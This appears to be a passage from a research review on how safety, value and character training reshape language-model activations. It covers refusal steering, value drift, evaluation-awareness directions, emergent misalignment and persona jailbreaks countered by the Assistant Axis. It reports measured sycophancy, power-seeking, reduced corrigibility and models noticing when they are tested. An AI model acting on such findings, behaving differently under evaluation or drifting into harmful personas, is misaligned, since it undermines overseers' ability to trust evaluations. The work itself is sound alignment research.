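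Steering experiments in the same study give some support to a mechanism that acts on a signal from earlier layers. In Gemma with reasoning, adding the refusal direction at layers 22 to 26, where harmful and harmless prompts differed strongly, lowered harmful answers from 36.0% to 17.2%. Adding it at the layers with the largest patching effects lowered them only from 38.0% to 32.8%. We would expect this if later layers turn an earlier signal into a refusal, but any change made earlier also has more layers in which to take effect.

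In Llama, the same kind of steering destroyed the model's accuracy on general knowledge questions, which the researchers take as a sign that safety and general ability overlap there. Llama's smaller activations could also explain the loss. Ma and colleagues measured a typical activation length of 182 in Qwen3-8B and 10 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, so a push of a given size is far larger relative to Llama's activations.

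The degree of gating seems to depend on the training method. In Jain and colleagues' small models, DPO and unlearning separated safe and unsafe inputs more than supervised fine-tuning did. In Nguyen and colleagues' larger models, adding written reasoning to the same prompts changed both the refusal direction and the components that produced it. The base model also matters, since Qwen relied on feed-forward components regardless of method. A result from a single method and model, such as DPO on GPT2-medium, is therefore weak evidence about safety training in general. We can't yet rank the methods by how gate-like they are, because Nguyen and colleagues did not measure how much each method moved activations on neutral text.

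## Following refusal and values through training checkpoints

Refusal is one of the easier effects of safety training to measure, because it usually shows in the first few words of an answer. Values are harder to measure. A commitment to honesty can affect medical advice or an opinion of a user's poem, and no fixed phrase identifies it. It may also depend on several features at once, such as what is true, what the user believes and how much the user wants praise.

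A refusal benchmark would give the same score to models that refuse in different ways. In an example from *Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025), Llama 3.1 8B refuses when asked where to buy steroids. Versions that the researchers trained to be sarcastic, poetic or caring also refuse, but one response includes a joke about Arnold Schwarzenegger and another describes rivers carving stone.

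Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, measure values through the positions a model takes. They ask 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion, and sample five answers to each. OpenAI's GPT-4o then estimates the probability that each answer supports, opposes or stays neutral on the topic. The model's value on topic T is the average of these estimates:

v(T) = average of p(stance | question, answer), over all questions on T and all sampled answers.

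Because the score is an average, a model that argues firmly for immigration half the time and firmly against it the other half gets the same score as one whose answers GPT-4o can't place on either side.

### What repeated measurement adds

Researchers can measure checkpoints, copies of the model saved during training, to find out which stage produced a change and whether the change was larger partway through than at the end. Comparing the model only before and after training can't show either.

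In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) followed one direction, which tracks whether the model is being evaluated, through four versions of OLMo 3: the base model, the versions after supervised fine-tuning and DPO, and a reasoning model. They estimated the direction from 16 pairs of prompts. In each pair, one prompt says the model is talking to a real user and the other says an AI evaluator.

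The later versions' directions had a cosine of only 0.72 with the base model's at 7 billion parameters and 0.83 at 32 billion, or angles of about 44° and 34°. The three later versions' directions all had cosines of at least 0.998 with one another, so essentially all of the change in direction happened during supervised fine-tuning. If only the later versions used a chat template, formatting could again explain part of the change.

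The direction's effect on behaviour kept changing after the direction itself had stabilised. Pushing activations towards its evaluation side made the models talk more about being tested, and this effect grew at each later stage. This looks like an existing feature gaining more influence over the output, a change that comparing directions alone would miss. Across individual prompts, though, the strength of the signal was still only weakly correlated with how clearly the model mentioned being tested (rank correlation below 0.19).

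Laubrock also traced a change to supervised fine-tuning, using two models with a checkpoint for each training stage. The models had to judge whether a person or an AI had written a German text. Probes could distinguish the two kinds of text, but the models used this information poorly in their answers, and post-training made the answers worse on average. Laubrock combined the lower layers of one checkpoint with the upper layers of another and found that the responsible weights were in the early layers. From the middle of the network onwards, copying activations from the positions after the text transferred the change between checkpoints, but copying activations from the text itself did not. Training can therefore change how a model uses a representation by changing weights early in the network.

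### Alignment during later task training

Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest study of this kind, *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*. They trained four instruction-tuned Qwen and Llama models, with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, on mathematics or programming. They then tested 15 aspects of alignment, including refusal, truthfulness, sycophancy, power-seeking and corrigibility (willingness to accept correction or shutdown). Because the models were already aligned, the study measures how later training disturbs alignment, not how safety training installs it.

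Supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions shifted the alignment scores by 4.96 percentage points on average. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks each answer, shifted them by 1.53. These averages ignore the direction of each change. Under supervised fine-tuning, scores rose for 28 of the 60 combinations of model and aspect and fell for 30, by as much as 26 points. The researchers consider the changes about equally beneficial and harmful.

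The two methods weren't closely matched. Supervised fine-tuning used two to four times the learning rate and more training steps, while the reinforcement learning objective included a small penalty for departing from the original model. When Elcock and colleagues added a similar penalty to supervised fine-tuning,

loss = supervised loss + β × KL(tuned model ‖ original model),

average drift in two of the models fell from 4.68 points with β = 0 to 2.29 with β = 0.5. Some of the advantage of reinforcement learning may simply come from staying closer to the starting point. Each run also used only one seed.

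To look inside the models, they took examples with and without each of seven concepts and measured how far apart the two sets' mean activations lay:

separation ratio = ‖μ₊ − μ₋‖ after training / ‖μ₊ − μ₋‖ before training.

Supervised fine-tuning reduced the separation of several concepts, including refusal and power-seeking, while reinforcement learning largely preserved it. The loss was modest in a Qwen model trained on mathematics with a weak penalty, where the ratio for refusal was 0.87. The two sets would still be easy to distinguish if they were far apart before training. Because the ratio depends only on length, a concept's direction could turn by 90° and still have a ratio of 1.

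Across the trained checkpoints, changes in separation correlated with changes in behaviour:

| Concept | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking | −0.95 | −0.98 to −0.88 |
| Refusal | 0.81 | 0.54 to 0.92 |
| Self-awareness | 0.81 | 0.60 to 0.93 |
| Sycophancy | −0.78 | −0.91 to −0.49 |
| Stereotypes | 0.69 | 0.38 to 0.88 |
| Corrigibility | 0.65 | 0.29 to 0.85 |
| Coordination with other AIs | 0.57 | 0.19 to 0.82 |

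These relationships are strong, but their signs differ, so an auditor who saw a separation shrink would need to know the concept's usual pattern before deciding whether behaviour had improved or worsened. The amount of training could also drive both the separation and the behaviour, because a checkpoint that has trained longer, or without a penalty, tends to have changed more in every respect. It would help to know whether the separation for refusal predicts refusal better than it predicts, say, sycophancy.

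Some behaviours, such as sycophancy in one run, got worse early in supervised fine-tuning and then partly recovered. Comparing the model only before and after training would have missed this. Meanwhile, the model's activations kept moving further from those of the original model, although Elcock and colleagues give no figures for the distance. They infer that the recovery was not simply a return to the original representation.

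That seems right for the activation as a whole, but the part relevant to sycophancy could still have returned. Suppose training first moves an activation by 1 along a sycophancy direction and by 1 along an unrelated one, for a total distance of 1.41. By the end, the displacements are 0.3 and 2, so the total distance is 2.02. The behaviour and the part of the activation that matters for it have both mostly recovered. Tracking each concept's direction separately would distinguish this case from one in which the model produces the old behaviour in a new way.

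### Narrow training with broad effects

Narrow fine-tuning can do much more damage than training on mathematics. A model fine-tuned on insecure code or risky financial advice may start giving harmful answers to unrelated questions, which researchers call emergent misalignment. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) studied it mainly in two Qwen instruct models with 32 billion parameters.

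The better a model fitted the narrow data, the worse its answers to other questions usually became. The researchers tried various learning-rate schedules on the financial data, looking for a run that learned the bad advice but stayed safe elsewhere, and found none. When one run had a lower training loss than another, its harmlessness score on 320 questions about harmful topics was never more than about two points higher out of 100.

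They then compared activations before and after fine-tuning, using the users' prompts without the answers. They found the 128 main directions in which activations had shifted on the training prompts and used these to reconstruct the shift on each evaluation prompt. At the last token, the average cosine similarity between the reconstructed and actual shifts was about 0.7 to 0.9.

This is weaker than a prediction, because the reconstruction uses each evaluation prompt's actual shift to decide how much of each direction to include. The reconstruction shows that the two sets of shifts lie in largely the same space. A better test of prediction was to add the average shift on the training prompts to the original model's activations on the evaluation prompts. Halfway through the network, this brought them closer to the fine-tuned model's activations, but in the last layer it did not always help.

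Evaluation prompts also shifted more like the training prompts when the original model already represented the two similarly. At the last token, this overlap explained 84% of the variation in reconstruction quality halfway through the network and 26% in the last layer. Overlap with random directions explained less than 5%.

The change affects a broad range of inputs, although a limited set of directions describes most of it. If it applied only to financial questions, it would not have appeared on most of these prompts. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the models fail to learn when not to apply the new behaviour because the training examples are too alike. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) likewise reports that narrow training produced strong biases in activations.

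Bad advice may not account for all of the shift. Zhang and colleagues also trained on chemistry questions from Stack Exchange, once with the most upvoted answers and once with the most downvoted. Even the upvoted answers caused some broad misalignment, though less than the downvoted ones. A model fine-tuned on good answers would therefore be a useful baseline for the activation shifts, which the researchers measured only after training on financial advice and insecure code.

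If their explanation is right, the training data may affect whether a gate forms. Safety data usually mix harmful requests with harmless ones that the model should answer, so the model has to learn to tell them apart. A value such as honesty is supposed to apply almost everywhere, so training on it does less to encourage a gate and may shift activations on many more inputs.

### The stage that sets values

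Bhatia and colleagues trained four base models from the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families and tested them every few hundred steps to find when their values changed. For supervised fine-tuning, they used two popular datasets that were not designed to teach values. WildChat contains real conversations with an older OpenAI model, and Alpaca contains synthetic instructions and answers.

On immigration, training a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on WildChat raised its probability of a neutral answer by 0.38, and almost all of that rise came in the first 9% of training. Training the same model on Alpaca raised the probability of a neutral answer by only 0.01 but that of a supportive answer by 0.15. These shifts match the stances most common in the datasets. Among examples related to the test questions, 72% of those in WildChat were neutral and 67% of those in Alpaca were supportive.

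Bhatia and colleagues report that later preference optimization on standard datasets caused little or no drift, but on climate change one method raised supportive answers by 0.27 and another by 0.20, both more than the 0.15 from Alpaca. Still, the stances were mostly stable. The researchers found that the chosen and rejected answers in these datasets differ mainly in style and seldom in the position they take, which plausibly explains the stability.

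They therefore built 9,453 pairs in which one answer supported a position and the other opposed it. When the supportive answer was marked as preferred, DPO raised support for immigration by 0.53 and SimPO raised it by 0.15. PPO left it unchanged, probably because PPO penalizes departures from the model it starts with. Preference training can therefore change a model's values too. In ordinary pipelines, supervised fine-tuning sets those values partly because the later data seldom conflict with them.

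Google DeepMind's interpretability team found a similar pattern in much larger models. They applied only supervised fine-tuning to the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. The resulting models scored very similarly to the production models on tests of harmful answers, unnecessary refusals, alignment dilemmas and cheating. Supervised data can include answers from earlier models that had been through every stage of training, so training on it might pass on some of what those models learned from reinforcement learning.

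Both studies measured only behaviour. Researchers can use the results to choose which checkpoints to examine, but they don't show whether a rapid change in stance comes from changed representations or from stronger use of existing ones.

### Persona directions inherited from pretraining

The best internal evidence concerns personas, the characters a model can adopt. Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025. According to Maiya and colleagues, the method elicits a trait using a written description of it, finds the corresponding direction in activation space, and then uses that direction to monitor or steer the trait.

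*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) extracted persona vectors for four traits at many points in the pretraining of OLMo 3 7B. Vectors from early checkpoints still steered the fully post-trained model, so it reuses directions formed in pretraining. By contrast, the refusal direction that Du and colleagues extracted from base Llama barely affected the instruct model. Post-training mostly changed how strongly OLMo expressed each trait, though it may also have added new directions. The traits were suppressed mainly during DPO, while stances and evaluation awareness changed mostly during supervised fine-tuning, so a model may not acquire its character at any single stage.

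Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied the default character that post-training gives a chatbot in *The Assistant Axis*. They had three instruct models play 275 roles, such as consultant, pirate and ghost, and averaged the activations over the answers in each role. The Assistant Axis is the model's mean activation when it answers as itself minus the mean over the roles. Pushing activations towards the Assistant end made the models less likely to comply with jailbreaks that ask them to adopt a harmful persona. The models usually redirected the conversation to something harmless instead of refusing.

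In one comparison, Lu and colleagues gave the base version of Gemma 2 27B the text that its instruct version had written in each role. They found that the main directions separating the roles were nearly identical in the two models. Using the same text makes the comparison fair, but it also makes agreement more likely, because pirates and consultants write differently and any capable language model would probably represent that difference.

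The other comparison is more convincing because it involves changing what the base model writes. Lu and colleagues added the instruct model's axis to the base versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and had them continue phrases such as "My job is to". The continuations described more therapists and consultants, and fewer people with a religious purpose. The researchers conclude that the axis mainly comes from helpful human characters in the pretraining text, and that post-training later adds associations such as being an AI.

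Post-training seems to hold the model near the Assistant end only loosely. In simulated conversations, models stayed there while coding but drifted away when users were distressed or pressed them about their own nature. The researchers limited this drift with a rule applied in several neighbouring layers:

h ← h − v · min(h · v − τ, 0).

Here v is the axis, h is the activation and τ is the lowest value allowed. The rule raises h · v to τ when it is below τ and otherwise leaves it unchanged. This reduced harmful responses to persona jailbreaks by nearly 60% without lowering overall scores on four capability benchmarks. The rule is effectively a gate that researchers built by hand on an inherited direction, so its success doesn't mean that ordinary safety training builds such a gate.

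### Training on a constitution

A constitution here is a written list of the values or traits a model should have. Maiya and colleagues wrote one for each of 11 characters, with about ten first-person statements in each, and trained three instruct models on each constitution. A larger model first answered in character, and the smaller model was trained with DPO to prefer those answers to its own. The smaller model then wrote 12,000 reflections on its character and conversations with itself, and was trained to imitate them.

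To measure the result, the researchers asked each model to pick one of two traits, such as pedantic or supportive, and answer in that manner without naming its choice. Another model judged which trait it had picked. Thousands of these choices gave each model a ranking of about 150 traits. Before training, the rankings of the three models had an average correlation of 0.44. After training on a constitution about love for all living beings, the average was 0.87.

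When users told the models to stop role-playing, the trained models also stayed in character more consistently than models that had only been instructed to play the part. Maiya and colleagues call this a deeper change, but their evidence is entirely behavioural. It doesn't show whether the training reused a persona direction, created a feature or altered the geometry broadly. The three models could have arrived at the same character through different internal changes.

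In *ATLAS*, Seneque, Ho and colleagues (2026) compared the activations of a 1-billion-parameter Gemma model with and without a small set of extra weights trained on a constitution. They subtracted one set of activations from the other and identified a local structure that appeared in 310 of 320 reviewed responses, including all 84 in which the behavioural score had changed.

This points to some geometric change, but the study doesn't show that the structure causes the behaviour. When the researchers patched in a compact version of the structure, the model did slightly worse than when left alone, and patching the perpendicular directions had the same effect. They also report a matching structure in a Phi model and in recordings from mouse frontal cortex. The Phi model had no constitution training and only received the text in its prompt. Its responses were labelled by one reviewer, who could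 see which condition each came from. The mouse result comes from five animals, with an average AUC of 0.72.

None of these persona and constitution studies shows that value training creates a new feature. The persona studies provide evidence that training reuses existing directions, while most of the evidence for broader geometric change comes from narrow fine-tuning and training on unrelated tasks. As of December 2026, there seems to be no published study that trains matched copies of a base model, one on a constitution and the other on neutral data, and tracks their activations on ordinary text across checkpoints.

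The models that Maiya and colleagues released could fill part of this gap, since they cover the same 11 characters in three model families with known starting points. But the researchers trained them with LoRA, which restricts the change in each weight matrix to a small number of directions, so a finding that character training makes low-rank changes to the weights would partly reflect the use of LoRA.
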